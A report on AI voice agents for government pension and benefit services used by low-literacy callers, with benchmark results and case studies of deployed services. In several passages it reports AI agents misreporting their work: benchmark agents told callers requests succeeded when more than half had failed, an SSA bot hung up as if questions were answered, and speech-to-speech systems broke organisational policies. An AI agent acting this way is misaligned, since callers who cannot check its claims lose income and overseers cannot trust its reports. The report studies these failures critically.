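# Voice agents for government services used by people with low literacy: uncertainty, consent, confirmation and errors

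## Who the callers are and how a voice agent works

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can look things up or take actions for the caller. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated customer calls, reports that banks already use them for card-service requests and clinics use them for intake and reminders. *VISAGENT* (2026) describes one for the 114 telephone hotline that lets callers say what they need in their own words, whereas older services made them follow recorded prompts, press keys or talk to an operator. Government offices have another reason to consider voice agents, because some of the people who depend on benefits and pensions cannot use the offices' usual letters, forms and websites. A low-literacy caller is someone who cannot read, or cannot read well enough to check a written message without help. The conversation therefore has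 to cover everything that other people would handle on paper or a screen.

This report returns several times to an invented case. A widow in her sixties lives on a monthly state pension paid into her bank account. Two payments have not arrived. She received a letter but cannot read it, and the neighbour who glanced at it said only that it was something about the bank. Her bank had closed the account, so a payment bounced, and the pension office suspended her pension until she supplied new details. She has since opened an account elsewhere and has a card with the number on it. She rings the pension office, where a voice agent answers, to find out why the money stopped and to have future payments sent to the new account. To explain why the money stopped, the agent only has to give a correct answer. When it changes the account, one wrong digit may send her income to a stranger. Changing the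 account is therefore a consequential action, meaning one that changes money, an entitlement or an official record and is expensive or hard to undo.

### The callers

The official literacy rate is the share of adults who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* puts the 2024 rate at 88% worldwide, up from 86% in 2015, and at 69% in sub-Saharan Africa. Worldwide, 739 million adults cannot do this, according to UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026). Two-thirds of them are women, as UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* notes, and most live in sub-Saharan Africa or Central and Southern Asia.

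The figure of 739 million is too low for designing a service. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) cautions that the literacy rate does not show whether people can fill out a job application or read health instructions. When the OECD tested adults in 31 mostly rich countries and economies in 2023, 31% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy. People at that level typically struggle to find one stated fact in a short text or fill out a basic form, according to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*. Based on the breakdown in the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, about a quarter of adults in these places have low literacy, excluding those who are weak only with numbers.

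A non-literate person cannot read or write even a simple sentence. *Comparing Semiliterate and Illiterate Users' Ability to Transition from Audio+Text to Text-Only* (Findlater, Balakrishnan and Toyama, 2009) defines semi-literate people as those who have basic literacy but cannot read and write fluently. In that study, only the semi-literate participants came to rely less on audio with practice. Most of the OECD's low-skilled adults are closer to semi-literate. They usually understand a simple sentence, but slowly and with mistakes. They took a median of 5.8 seconds to judge whether one sentence made sense, against about 4 for the best readers. A follow-up text message may therefore be of some use to a semi-literate caller, but a non-literate caller would need help to use it. Migrants make up 38% of the slowest and least accurate group. Some of them presumably read well in another language,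 and an agent that speaks only the official language does not solve their problem.

Poor reading does not imply poor arithmetic. In field studies across several countries, Matthews (2019), in *Measuring Numeracy for Financial Inclusion*, found that illiterate adults count cash with reasonable accuracy, do basic sums in their heads and can often read single digits. What they cannot read is a long number, because that requires knowing what each position and each zero stands for. In two national surveys, of about 3,000 adults each, interviewers read out a sum of money and asked people to pick it from five written versions. In Myanmar 36% failed, and in Côte d'Ivoire 45%, and these samples included people who read perfectly well. Over a quarter in each country chose a figure of the wrong order of magnitude, as CGAP's *Financial Innumeracy* reports. (CGAP, the Consultative Group to Assist the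 Poor, funded the surveys.)

Research on children in India supports the same conclusion. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), more than a third of working children solved a market problem that only 1% of schoolchildren solved.

The widow very likely knows the exact amount of her monthly pension and would notice if the agent said the wrong sum. Her experience with money wouldn't help her notice a wrong digit in her account number, because the number is long and doesn't represent an amount. But she can probably read it from the card one digit at a time.

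She is also likely to be comfortable with the telephone. *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* (Medhi Thies, 2014) reports that non-literate people use phones mainly for talking, and that many dial every number in full because the contact list is too hard to use. It also collects evidence that schooling affects how well people repeat made-up words or memorise words that sound alike. Most of this evidence comes from North America and Western Europe and may be culturally biased. Still, a reference code is much like a made-up word, so asking a caller to remember one seems a poor substitute for sending a letter.

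### One turn of a call

Suppose the widow says, "The pension has not come for two months, and I have a new account, it's four, seven... no, wait... four, one, seven." In the conventional design, separate programs process her words one after another before she hears a reply.

The system must determine when she has finished speaking, which engineers call endpointing. One program detects whether anyone is speaking. The system then uses the silence, and in newer designs the meaning of the words so far, to judge whether her turn is over. People often pause when they read digits off a card, and a system that mistakes a pause for the end gets only part of the account number. *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), separates this question from a more important one, which is when the system has enough evidence to rely on its interpretation of what she said. The survey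 calls that point the commitment boundary. Before it, "four, seven" is a guess that the system can drop without consequence. Once the system has written the number into a record or a request, somebody has to undo the entry if it is wrong.

Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A plain transcript loses tone and hesitation, so it keeps the word "wait" without the doubt in the caller's voice. Some transcription errors do far more harm than others. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless, even though it scores almost perfectly on word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken).

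A language model then reads the transcript, along with the office's instructions and the conversation so far. It writes either a reply or a request to a tool. Tools are functions that connect the agent to the office's systems. One tool might look up past payments, and another might replace the bank details.

The office can put its rules in the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow, or in the code of the tools, which the model cannot get around. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen voice systems through 100 deliberately difficult calls about utility bills, with a program playing the caller. The tools' code blocked all account access until the caller had passed an identity check. The agents respected that restriction in 99.0% of calls, but made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8%. The 99.0% is slightly inflated, because a call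 in which the caller never passed the check counts as a success if the agent disclosed nothing. Even so, code is the better place for any rule that must never be broken.

Sending a request to a tool also does not prove that the request worked. The pension system may reject the new account number, or accept the request and leave the record unchanged. The agent can confirm which account the next payment will go to only by checking the record again.

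Finally, speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Bogavelli and colleagues found that most errors at this stage were in codes made of letters and digits, where listeners are least able to notice them.

Newer speech-to-speech systems replace most of the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio, though separate software may still run the tools. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, they were better at speaking at the right moment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three speech-to-speech systems scored 0.82 to 0.83 and the seven chained systems scored 0.28 to 0.58. When the simulated callers had a French accent, the chained systems' task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on average, while the speech-to-speech systems showed no significant loss of accuracy. The speech-to-speech systems broke the organisation's policies in more conversations, although the chained systems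 left more calls unfinished and so had fewer chances to break a policy.

In the later test by Meyer and colleagues, speech-to-speech systems took the top four places, and the best completed 44.7% of calls. Six of the eight systems that were not speech-to-speech used the same small language model, so the design of the audio path cannot explain the whole gap. One of those six beat two of the speech-to-speech systems.

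The chain has a considerable advantage for a pension office because it produces text at each step: a transcript of the caller's words, the requests to the tools, and the reply to be spoken. If the widow calls a month later because her money went to the wrong place, a clerk can find the wrong digit and see which program introduced it. With a single model, the clerk has only a recording and the tool requests, and must infer how the model interpreted her words.

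### What text does for people who can read

Most services lean on text without anyone having decided that they should. The table sets out what a reader gets from it.

| What text allows | What fails when there is only speech |
|---|---|
| Rereading | A condition that the caller missed is gone unless she asks for it again, and she may not know that she missed it. |
| Checking a spelling or a number | A misheard name or digit goes into the record unseen. |
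| Comparing options | She must hold one option in memory while listening to the next. |
| Keeping proof | If the office's record differs from what she asked for, she has only her word. |
| Showing it to someone else | A daughter or an adviser gets the caller's recollection of the call, without the detail that would reveal a mistake. |

Checking is the best-measured function, though all the measurements come from simulations. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, simulated callers considered 2,072 calls successful, but 54.2% of those had failed. The caller heard something like "your payment is recorded" and could not check whether it was. A literate caller could not check during the call either, but she can read the letter or statement that arrives some days later, while the widow finds out when her next payment does not arrive.

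People who cannot read do get help, but it can put their money at risk. In the FinDev Gateway interview *Brett Matthews, My Oral Village* (2020), Matthews describes people who use digital finance by handing their PIN to a relative. CGAP surveys found that 32% of users of digital financial services in Burkina Faso need help to use them, as do 17% in Côte d'Ivoire and 16% in Senegal. A relative who knows the PIN and knows that the account holder cannot read the balance could steal from the account. Probably the best argument for a voice agent is that the widow could deal with her own pension in private. But nobody else would be there to notice mistakes, so the agent has to be good enough to work without that check.

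### When such an agent is aligned

Such an agent is aligned when it does what the caller intends within the programme's rules, is truthful about what it does not know, gets the caller's informed agreement before taking any consequential action, and lets people find and reverse its errors.

Each part rules out something that a fluent agent could easily do. The widow said "four, seven" and then corrected herself, so an agent that stores the first version has not recorded what she meant. She might ask the office to pay her son instead. If the rules require an account in her own name, the agent should refuse, explain why, and tell her what she can do. If her record shows "suspended" without a reason, the agent should tell her that it cannot see the reason, even if a guess about the bank would sound plausible. A "yes" to a question she did not understand is not informed agreement. The office should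 keep the old details, the time of the change and a record of what she said, so that a human worker can find and correct an error before another payment goes out.

The last of these requirements is close to what Xu and colleagues call agency closure. After an authorised action, the system observes what changed, compares it with what the user intended, repairs any mismatch and tells the user the outcome. They warn that a component's report of success is not independent evidence if the same component made the decision.

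The agency that pays for the agent does not always want what the caller wants, and cost is the clearest example. Meyer and colleagues report that the system with the lowest cost per completed call, $0.22, completed 19.0% of its calls. The three best systems completed roughly 40 to 45%, at about $0.47 per completed call. An office that chose by cost per completed call would buy the cheapest system, and about four in five callers would hang up without getting everything they had called for. This measure leaves out the callers' wasted time and the second call or bus fare to the office.

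Short replies suit people who cannot reread. But the steps that protect this caller most, such as repeating the account number or explaining the change again in other words, make the call longer, so an agency that rewards short calls discourages them.

Fraud control is harder still, because it also protects the widow from a thief who wants to change the account that receives her pension. The identity check in the same test asked for an account number, a full name and one more detail, which could be a postal code, the last four digits of a card or the amount of the last bill. Many customers would read these off a document. When a detail was wrong, the tool did not reveal which one, and after three failures it locked, leaving only a transfer to a human. This is sensible against an impostor fishing for information, but it gives a widow who has swapped two digits no hint of what to correct. If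 her neighbour reads the number out for her in the background, the call also starts to sound like fraud.

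## What deployed services do, and how much to let an agent do

An agent needs far more authority to change a widow's account than to explain why her pension stopped. Voice services can be sorted by how much the agent can do, and one service may work at several levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | In the widow's case |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Answer questions about rules and programmes without knowing who is calling | Tell her that a pension can stop when a bank account closes |
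| Reading a record | Look up the caller's own file | Tell her that a payment to her old account bounced |
| Filling in a form | Take the caller's answers and submit a request | File a change of account for a clerk to approve |
| Changing a record | Alter the file itself | Replace the old account number |
| Moving money | Send a payment | Pay out the two missed pensions |

Most of the services that governments and charities have launched stay on the first two levels.

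### General information

In April 2023, volunteers brought a chatbot called Jugalbandi to the north Indian village of Biwan. Villagers typed or recorded a question on WhatsApp. Software turned recordings into text and translated them into English, a GPT model found the relevant government programme, and software translated the answer back and converted it to speech. According to Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access*, Jugalbandi covered 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 programmes. One farmer, like the widow, wanted to know why his payments had stopped. Jugalbandi searched information about programmes, so it could presumably tell him the rules but not what had happened to his own payments.

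Accounts of Jugalbandi's later history conflict. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that helped to build it, reports that India's IT ministry adopted Jugalbandi and turned it into Bhashini, the government's language-technology platform. But Microsoft dates Bhashini to July 2022, before Jugalbandi reached Biwan, and lists a Bhashini translation model among Jugalbandi's parts. The ministry may have taken over some of the work, but Bhashini already existed. Thoughtworks also credits Jugalbandi with empowering millions of people, but doesn't say how many used it or received benefits through it. In Microsoft's account, one student had used it to find a scholarship and was still waiting to hear whether she had won it.

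Viamo, a social enterprise, launched Ask Viamo Anything in Zambia in May 2023. Callers dial a short number, ask a question aloud and hear ChatGPT's reply, so the service works on the most basic phone. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025) reports that about 36,000 people had asked some 614,000 questions by January 2025, and that 95% of the questions got an answer, whether right or wrong. Government agencies approve Viamo's older recorded messages before callers hear them, but Viamo does not fully control what ChatGPT produces.

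The service runs only in English, the first language of about 2% of Zambians. In a sample of 344 daily users, 78% were under 25, and some of those interviewed played the answers aloud to classmates. Most of the daily users can therefore probably read. People in the pilot made an average of 25 calls in the months after launch, up from 5 before, but Viamo had chosen people who already called often and had no comparison group. Deshpande suggests measuring impact in future by comparing users with non-users. Even the experienced callers in the pilot submitted many empty questions until Viamo gave them examples of what to ask.

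An agent that only gives information can still do serious damage if its answer is wrong. Farm Vaidya, an Indian start-up, built a voice agent that advises Telugu-speaking farmers by phone, with technical advice from the food policy institute IFPRI. In *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, Babu and Ramadugo warn that a wrong pesticide dose can destroy a farmer's whole crop, and report that the system sometimes gave wrong doses or skipped questions it needed to ask. Open-source speech recognition had error rates of 50% or more in field conditions. The company responded by restricting the agent's sources to university and government advisories, instructing it to ask farmers questions, and collecting more than 5,000 local terms that no dataset contained.

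The trials covered more than 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of live conversation. Babu and Ramadugo give no error rate after the changes and no data on yields or income. Ramadugo is the company's chief executive. IFPRI's *From Pilots to Proof* (2026) argues that many digital farming projects stall because their owners expand them before evaluating them rigorously.

India launched a national service of this kind, Bharat-VISTAAR, in February 2026. It opened with crop advice, information on government schemes and a phone number for farmers without smartphones, as Tech Observer reports. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, advertises "140M+ farmers connected" in *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026). In August the agriculture ministry told parliament that the platform had served a little over 300,000 farmers, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches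 over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026). The larger figure seems to count everyone who could use the service.

### Reading the caller's record

Kisan e-Mitra comes closest to answering the widow's first question. It answers questions about PM-KISAN, an Indian programme that pays landholding farming families 6,000 rupees a year in three instalments. The service began in five languages, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Kisan e-Mitra* (2023), and now works in eleven. Farmers type, speak or tap a common question on the programme's website or app. Wadhwani AI, which added the language-model features in 2024, says the system sorts each question into one of 49 categories, such as payment status or registration, and fills in a prepared reply with the farmer's data.

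As long as the software keeps to the prepared text, its replies cannot contain invented rules, but it can still pick the wrong reply or have none for an unusual case. Officials could check all 49 categories of reply once, then use a sample of questions to test how often the software picks the right one.

The government's published query counts are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 Ramnath Thakur, a junior agriculture minister, told parliament that Kisan e-Mitra handled over 20,000 queries a day and had resolved more than 9.2 million (Agri Times, 2025). In February 2026 he gave a total of more than 9.5 million and a rate of over 8,000 a day (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives*, 2026). The total had grown by about 300,000 in ten months, or roughly 1,000 a day.

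Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* reports over 3 million resolved grievances for more than 290,000 farmers, or about ten each. This is probably a count of answered questions rather than solved problems, because a farmer whose problem had been solved would have little reason to keep coming back.

Thakur's February reply answered five members of parliament who had asked whether the government had evaluated the outcomes of its digital farm services, including Kisan e-Mitra. Thakur said it had, but for Kisan e-Mitra gave only the number of languages and queries. In August Thakur told the upper house that the government had made no specific assessment of AI's impact on farming, IndiAgri reports. Such assessments are feasible. The government has survey results for monsoon forecasts that it sent by text message, and 31–52% of the farmers surveyed had adjusted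 their sowing or land preparation, according to Lokmat Times. The government could use a similar survey to ask PM-KISAN farmers whether the missing instalment arrived.

### Filling in forms and beyond

Ukraine added voice to Diia.AI, the assistant on its government services portal, in July 2026. Users can ask it to check their insurance record or order an income certificate, so it both reads records and submits requests. *Just say your request* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) presents the feature as helpful for people who find it hard to type or read from a screen. They still have to open the portal, allow voice in the settings and press a button. The portal also saves each answer as text, which is of little use to someone who cannot read.

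The ministry's announcement contains no figures on use or accuracy. Users can rate each answer with a like or dislike, but someone who believes a wrong answer may well press "like". FormBharo, a form-filling pilot, has the same level of authority.

In January and February 2026, twenty organisations in India, including state governments and central ministries, tried voice agents. The agents asked people set questions in local languages and turned the replies into data, in effect filling in forms for the organisations. EkStep Foundation, which hosted the programme, reports 7.4 million minutes of conversation with about 5 million people. That averages about 90 seconds per person, enough for a short survey but hardly for a benefit application. The foundation's figures do not show how many replies the agents recorded correctly.

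On 18 February the IT ministry launched VoicERA, open-source software for building such agents, according to News On AIR's *MeitY launches VoicERA at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). VoicERA runs on Bhashini and joins telephone lines, speech recognition, language models and speech synthesis. It is a kit, so each office that uses it must decide what its own agent may change. More offices will soon face that decision. Karnataka's government was discussing pilots with the voice company ElevenLabs in August, according to Rediff's *Karnataka Government To Pilot ElevenLabs Voice AI For Skilling And Public Services* (2026). IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026) reports that NITI Aayog and Bhashini agreed to develop voice bots the same month.

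None of these operators describes an agent that changes bank details or an entitlement on its own. But voice payment services in India operate at the top level, where the agent moves money.

### The US Social Security phone agent

The best-documented service is the national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people. Callers tend to be older or disabled and are not mainly people with low literacy, so the service is better evidence about running a phone agent at scale than about serving people who cannot read.

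The Social Security Administration tested a phone bot under President Biden and shelved it as not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then its chief information officer, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that the team wanted to clean up the policy data first so that answers would be accurate and consistent. The next administration launched a bot in April 2025, and by July the agency said it was handling nearly 41% of calls.

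Callers complained of canned answers. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot gave stock answers to general questions, and pressing keys did nothing. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, made about 25 test calls for its *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, and describes them as unscientific. The bot could not answer some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. It also confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme with different rules. When the tester asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the website, and it did so again when the tester repeated the question.

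Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who wanted to know whether the agency had processed a challenge to an overpayment. The bot talked about a railroad retirement programme instead. It disconnected other clients as if it had answered their questions. Dama also said that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

Several of these failures happened because the bot had only general answers. It answered 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), but McGing and Dama's client were asking about particular cases. Such an agent has to recognise a question about the caller's own file and pass it to somebody who can open that file.

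The inspector general's audit came out in December 2025, after Senator Elizabeth Warren had questioned the agency's figures. The line received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation, which includes older self-service options as well as the bot, handled 35 million of them, and employees handled 33 million. About 25 million calls ended without service, because the lines were busy, the caller gave up or missed a callback, or the agency never made the callback. People who asked for a callback waited 108.6 minutes on average. At the end of each day, the agency cancelled the callbacks it had not made.

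The Social Security Administration's headline figure, the average speed of answer, was about 15 minutes, but it counted callers who accepted the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes. People who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

The audit has even less information on how well automation served people. In SSA's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation could not take the survey. The auditors checked the agency's call data but not whether the bot's answers were right. A caller who heard about railroad pensions and hung up could therefore count as served.

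In its defence, the Social Security Administration says the audit found its published figures accurate and its service better. The agency's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) emphasises that average waits fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September, and that it served 65% more callers than a year earlier. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the agency had changed the published figures to avoid discouraging people from calling. Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) reports an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026.

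The improvement is real, but the bot is not its only cause. The average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when the agency began making about 1,000 field office workers available to answer the national line each day. Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that such staffing shifts move the delays elsewhere.

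Faster answers also do not always solve the problem. The National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates' *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 187 advocates who deal with the agency for clients. More than 70% said they could not resolve a client's issue in two or fewer attempts. Advocates see the hard cases, and most of their complaints were about human staff. More than 50 had clients who had trouble changing their direct deposit details, which the widow needs to do.

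### Usage and outcomes

As of December 2026, no published trial or audit of any of these services appears to have measured whether callers got the right answer or received the benefit they were due. Bad service can raise a usage count, because a caller who gets a useless answer and calls again adds two queries to the total.

BlueDots, a job-matching service in the Indian city of Ghaziabad, comes closest to reporting an outcome. Its operator, EkStep Foundation, says employers now find a relevant candidate in under two days, down from over two weeks, but gives no comparison with employers who did not use the service.

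A pension office could measure outcomes fairly easily. A clerk could listen to a random sample of calls and check each answer against the caller's file. The office could also count how many people who called about a suspended pension received their next payment.

### The cost of caution

The alternative to an imperfect agent is often no help at all, which is a good argument for launching quickly. EkStep argues that voice AI already works and that the remaining question is how fast organisations can adopt it. Part of its case is that advisers cannot reach every village when farmers need them, and that printed guides are useless to people who cannot read.

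A case from the American line closely resembles the widow's. Dolores Taylor, 84, lives in a remote town in Alaska. Her old bank account had closed and her Social Security payments had stopped. She could not reach an employee at the local office or on the national line, and she says the callback she requested never came. The website did not recognise her middle initial and locked her out. The field office in Anchorage was a flight or a six-hour ferry ride away. AARP reports that a senator's office finally resolved the problem. An agent with the power to change her bank details might have done so in one call.

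Fraud checks can also stop legitimate payments. A woman in Texas lost her payments after her bank changed its routing number and the agency flagged her account. She had to borrow from her family and travel to an office to prove her identity. The agency estimated that its new identity checks for direct deposit changes would affect about 5.8 million people, according to KFF Health News.

So an office should compare its agent with what callers get today, including the callers who never get through. That comparison favours letting an agent explain rules and read out records fairly soon, but it gives much less support for letting the agent change bank details on its own. The agents that Meyer and colleagues tested made the right account changes in little more than half of the simulated calls, and callers often didn't notice the failure. Taylor knew she still had a problem and kept trying. If an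 agent wrongly told the widow that it had changed her account, she would stop trying until another payment failed to arrive.

### Setting the agent's authority

The office should begin by listing each action separately. An entry such as "handles bank changes" is too broad, because it covers explaining the rule, taking down a number, changing the record and releasing the missed payments.

For each action, the office should then write down the worst plausible error and how much it would harm the caller, preferably in terms she would use, such as the loss of a month's income. Wrongly turning someone away counts as an error too. How reversible an error is depends on who would notice it, how soon, and whether the office could still correct it. The office should assume that a caller who cannot read will not notice a mistake in a letter or text message.

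| Action | Worst likely error | Can the office undo it? | Starting authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule | An eligible caller hears that she does not qualify | Perhaps not, because she may never apply and nobody will know | Agent, using approved answers |
| Read out payment status | A stranger hears her details | No | Agent, after an identity check enforced in code |
| Take down a new account number | One wrong digit | Yes, if a clerk catches it before the change takes effect | Agent prepares the request, clerk approves it |
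| Replace the account on file | Her pension goes to a stranger | Only after a payment goes missing, and the money may be gone | Clerk |
| Release missed payments | Two months' income goes to the wrong account | As above, with more money at stake | Clerk |

How much to let an agent do at first also depends on evidence from similar callers, in the same language and on the same kind of phone line. Viamo's calls in English are weak evidence for a service in Bemba, another language spoken in Zambia. An office without such evidence can let the agent prepare requests and have clerks approve them.

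Suppose 1,000 callers a month want to change the account their pension is paid into, and the agent gets 2% of the account numbers wrong. If no clerk checks the changes, 20 people could lose a month's pension. At five minutes each, checking all 1,000 would take about 83 hours, or roughly half of one clerk's month, which seems a small amount of work to prevent those losses.

The approvals also show how often the agent is wrong. If clerks check a random sample of 300 requests and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (the upper 95% limit is about three divided by the number of requests checked). This only works if the clerks compare the number in each request with the recording or the bank's records, because a check against the agent's transcript would miss any digit the agent misheard. The office can then decide whether the error rate is low enough to let the agent make the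 change itself, and withdraw that permission if errors rise.

Clerk approval needs a deadline, or it will leave people without service, as critics of this caution argue. The office should carry unfinished requests over to the next day, which SSA does not do with its callbacks, and clear them before the next payment run. If it cannot find the staff to do that, the case for letting the agent change the account is stronger, because the widow is already living without her pension.

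## Choosing between speech, keypad, pictures and a human operator

After deciding what the agent may do, the office has to choose how callers will exchange information with it. They can speak, use keypad input (pressing the phone's number keys to answer), tap pictures on a smartphone, or talk to a human operator. Several of the most careful comparisons among people who read poorly date from around 2009, when speech systems accepted only fixed commands. That technology is obsolete, but the researchers also recorded problems that better speech recognition does not solve. Participants feared breaking the phone, forgot earlier options and went silent when confused.

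### Speech against keypad

*A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces* (Patel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2009) tested a farm information line with 45 farmers in Gujarat, in western India. Nearly three-quarters had less than an eighth-grade education. Each used either speech or the keypad, without training, to hear announcements, find a radio programme and record a question. Farmers completed 74% of tasks with the keypad and 61% with speech. They rated 49% of the spoken tasks as difficult or very difficult, compared with 30% of the keypad tasks.

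The speech version understood only single words from a short menu, which the farmers found unnatural. Its recogniser, built for American English, was 94% accurate, but most tasks needed several commands, which gave errors more chances to occur. Farmers using speech completed 67% of tasks when the recogniser made no errors and 42% when it made one or more, which implies that roughly a quarter of the spoken tasks contained an error. Recognition errors explain only part of the gap between speech and keypad, because farmers completed 74% of tasks with the keypad, more than they did with error-free speech.

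*Speech vs. touch-tone* (Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues, 2009) found that well-designed speech significantly outperformed the keypad among community health workers in Pakistan, for both low-literate and literate users. Literacy affected success with both interfaces. In Botswana, *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems* (Sharma Grover, Plauche and colleagues, 2009) found that speech and the keypad performed about equally well.

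| | Patel and colleagues | Sherwani and colleagues | Sharma Grover and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Farmers in India | Community health workers in Pakistan | Caregivers of children with HIV in Botswana |
| Task | Find farm information, record a question | Look up health information | Look up health information |
| Recognition accuracy | 94% | 91% of valid commands | 100%, because a person did the recognising |
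| Training | None | Yes | Yes |
| Better performance | Keypad | Speech | No clear difference |
| Preferred by low-literate users | Neither | Keypad | Keypad |

The recognisers in India and Pakistan were about equally accurate and both had small vocabularies, so neither can explain the disagreement. Training is a better explanation. *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities* (2021) reports that the Pakistani project's speech interface performed well after a person had taken the health workers through tutorials. The health workers presumably also knew the subject they were asking about. A widow who rings once about her pension has had no tutorial, which makes her more like the Gujarati farmers. But a modern agent would let her speak in whole sentences, and having to speak in single words was one of the farmers' main difficulties.

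In Pakistan, the low-literate participants said speech was harder and they preferred the keypad, but on average they did better by speaking. Medhi Thies reports that when they found the system's language difficult, they hesitated to speak for fear of exposing their confusion in public, but kept pressing keys because nobody could tell they were guessing. An agent should therefore not assume that a silent caller has left or has nothing to say.

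People's stated preferences are weak evidence. Medhi Thies also describes an experiment in Bangalore with 450 interviews, in which people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a device they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was foreign and used a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it. An office that tests its own agent should count completed tasks and give much less weight to praise.

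### Text, pictures and a human operator

*Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) reports two experiments that cover more of these choices. In the first, 58 non-literate and semi-literate adults from poor districts of Bangalore tried to send 400 rupees to a sibling by phone. Each used text menus in the local language, a spoken dialogue, or hand-drawn pictures with recorded explanations. In the spoken version, a researcher listened to the answers and played the right recording, so the test excluded speech recognition errors. In the second experiment, 13 literate health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat reported patients' symptoms through an electronic form, a coded text message or a call to a human operator.

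| Task | Channel | Result | Average time | Prompts from a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send money | Text menus | 0 of 20 people finished | – | – |
| Send money | Speech | 13 of 18 finished | 5.2 minutes | 4 |
| Send money | Pictures | 20 of 20 finished | 13 minutes | 14 |
| Report symptoms | Electronic form | 4.2% of entries wrong | 1 min 39 s | None |
| Report symptoms | Text message | 4.5% wrong | 1 min 37 s | None |
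| Report symptoms | Human operator | 0.45% wrong | 2 min 20 s | None |

The times and prompts for sending money cover only the people who finished.

The perfect score overstates how well pictures worked. People were afraid that pressing a key would "spoil" the phone, and they needed an average of 14 reminders and encouragements from a researcher in the room to finish. The picture group had also watched a video that acted out how the service worked, while the others only heard an explanation. Medhi and colleagues themselves consider the picture system unsuitable for first-time users on their own.

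Some of the five people who failed with speech did not understand what mobile banking was, or did not know terms such as "account summary" even in their own language. Others thought the recording was a real person and kept answering "What, Sir?" A language model can respond to that question, but it can still confuse the widow by telling her that her "disbursement is suspended" when she knows only that the money has stopped.

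All seven people who had used an automated phone line before, for example to top up their phone credit, finished the task, but only six of the eleven newcomers did. Women were less likely to finish than men (six of ten did, against seven of eight). This seems to be largely because fewer women had used such a line. Figures in *A Comparison of Mobile Money-Transfer UIs for Non-Literate and Semi-Literate Users*, the first report of the experiment, by Medhi, Gautama and Toyama, imply that only two of the ten women had, compared with five of the eight men.

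The operator made only one error in about 220 entries. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which would still be better than the form or the text message. The operator repeated the answers back, and the one error was a slip in writing down what the caller had said. The experiment shows that a careful listener records data more accurately than a novice types it. But all the callers could read and had practised beforehand, so it does not show how well an operator copes with a confused caller.

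A trained person looking only at the submitted data could have spotted over a third of the 26 errors, such as numbers outside the possible range. Medhi and colleagues judged 12 of the errors dangerous to the patient, and only one of those could have been spotted this way. The partner organisation had planned to use electronic forms for a tuberculosis programme but switched to a human operator.

### Menus and memory

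Phone menus are hard for many people who read poorly, even when the menus contain no text. Medhi and colleagues drew on interviews with 90 people in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa, 56 of whom could not at first navigate a phone's menus. The other 34 could do the tasks on their own handset, but many had memorised a sequence of keys, and 23 of the 34 failed on a different model.

A later experiment, which Medhi Thies reviews, isolated the effect of menu depth. Sixty people in Bangalore searched for items among 40 pictures, arranged as a single list, a two-level menu or a four-level menu. The least literate got more than twice as many searches right with the list as with the four-level menu, and took half the time. *A comparison of list vs. hierarchical UIs on mobile phones*, by Medhi, Toyama and colleagues, found that the list also worked better on a phone, where it had to run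 over seven pages, but the study had only ten people in each group. Participants seemed not to understand that choosing one picture led to others beneath it.

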